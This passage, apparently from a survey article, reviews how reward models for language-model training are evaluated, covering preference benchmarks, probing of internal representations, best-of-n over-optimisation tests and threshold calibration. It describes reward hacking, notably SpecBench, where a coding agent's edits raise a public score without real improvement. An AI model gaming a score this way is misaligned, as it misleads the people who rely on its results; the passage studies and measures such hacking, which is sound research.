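The untrained model had a rating of 1178. The best reward model raised it to 1216, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of comparisons with the original. With four of the nine reward models, the rating fell slightly, but within the margin of error. The largest of them, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest rating. Among these strong reward models, higher *RewardBench* scores were correlated with lower ratings after training.

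The team used the votes to choose the measures for its own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. Pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Agreement with people on the ranking of 20 chatbots was almost useless as a predictor. Judging a reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average raised the correlation to as much as 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category.

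With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be an overestimate, for the same reason that best-of-n tends to select overrated responses. Several of the researchers built the two reward models that ranked highest. Blind voting protects the ranking from bias towards their own models, but the choice of measures needs to be confirmed on new reward models.

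The other half of the benchmark tests whether reward models can tell correct responses from incorrect ones, as a verifier does. It has 32 responses to each prompt, with prompts taken from five automatically checked benchmarks, including mathematics and code. The best reward model preferred the correct response to an incorrect one 69% of the time. On code, one popular reward model did so 44% of the time, worse than guessing, and many reward models chose a correct program less often as the number of candidates grew. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes a similar test for mathematics, AceMath-RewardBench, in which the reward model must identify correct solutions among several candidates.

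### Several qualities at once

A single accuracy figure can't show which qualities a reward model has learned. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) test six of these qualities separately with a benchmark, MRMBench. They remove the layer that produces the score, freeze the rest of the reward model, and train a small classifier on its internal representation of each response. The classifier predicts how people rated the response for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity.

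No reward model ranked high on all six qualities. On the harder version, which has three grades per quality, the model with the best average (67.0%) led on harmlessness and correctness but scored 3.6 points below a weaker model on verbosity. The reward models also differed only modestly from an ordinary language model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained on preferences as a reward model, averaged 62.0%.

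Some of the high scores may be less informative than they appear. On the easier complexity task, five reward models scored exactly 90.9%, which could happen if the classifier gave nearly every response the most common label. Even an accurate classifier shows only that the reward model's representation contains the information. The reward might not depend on that information, or might depend on it in the wrong direction. For example, a reward model has to detect length whether it rewards padding or penalises it.

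Wang, Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each in PPO. For every quality, classifier accuracy correlated with the trained policy's win rate at above 0.8. But these reward models differed only in their base model (3 or 8 billion parameters) and the amount of training data, so most measures of quality would probably have risen together.

The same representations can help during training. The team grouped them into clusters and discarded any response that was far from every cluster, because it considered the reward for such a response less trustworthy. The policy's win rate against its starting point was 62.5%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when the team discarded the same number of responses at random.

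### Tests that apply optimisation pressure

A fixed test set usually contains typical responses, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) assumes reward-model accuracy only on such responses. Some recent tests therefore optimise against the reward model and then check the result.

The test for over-optimization that takes the least compute is best-of-$n$ with a large $n$. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models this way on 1,000 prompts, with up to 405 responses to each, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5 nats. The responses chosen by the ordinary Bradley-Terry model had the highest proxy scores of the three and the lowest gold scores. The gold scores came from another reward model.

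Other tests use the reward model to train a policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) judges a reward model by how much the gold reward rises under RLOO, averaged over three runs for each combination of reward model and starting policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by the policies they produce under both best-of-n and PPO, then checks whether its fixed test gives the same ranking. Raychev and colleagues compare a judge's accuracy on human-written stories with the quality of the policy it trains. They point out that measuring agreement on those stories is different from measuring agreement on the stories a policy writes as it changes during training.

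Automatic checks also need this kind of test. In *SpecBench* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly edits a program to improve a public score, and a private score hidden from the agent measures whether the improvement is real. For code that speeds up model training, the private test runs the edited code inside complete training workloads. An edit counts as reward hacking if the public score improves and the private one doesn't. The benchmark reports how often this happens and how much the two improvements differ.

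### Matching the test to the use

For best-of-n, the test should concentrate on the responses with the highest scores. A developer who plans to use $n = 100$ can draw 100 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and ask experts to compare the highest-scoring of the 100 with the highest-scoring of the first 10. If the experts prefer the one from the first 10, the larger $n$ is making the chosen responses worse. This takes one comparison per prompt, and every comparison includes a response that the system would choose in use.

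A reward model for reinforcement learning needs to be tested on responses from the policy as it changes. Wen, Lou and colleagues found little benefit in testing on the policy's own responses, but they used responses from the policy before optimisation. Responses from a short trial run would be closer to those the reward model has to score later. The developer should also measure the reward variance on those responses.

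When a developer combines several rewards, each needs its own test on pairs of responses that differ only in the quality it is meant to measure. Otherwise, a helpfulness model could pass by rewarding politeness if the more helpful responses in the test were also more polite. The combined reward also needs a test on pairs where the qualities conflict, such as a correct dose with a spelling mistake and a wrong dose without one, to check how it weighs them against each other.

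If a reward model will be used to accept answers that score above a threshold, it needs a test that compares scores across prompts. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one prompt a 5 and the wrong answer a 4, and gives the right answer to another prompt a 2 and the wrong answer a 1. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But a threshold of 3 accepts both answers to the first prompt and neither answer to the second. It therefore accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, which is no better than accepting answers at random.

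One of Frick and colleagues' measures of correctness would not detect this fault. It estimates how often a correct response outscores a wrong one, including when the two answer different prompts, but it first rescales each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1. In the example, this rescaling raises the result from 75% to 100%. A developer who applies a fixed threshold should instead measure the true and false positive rates at that threshold, using the original scores.
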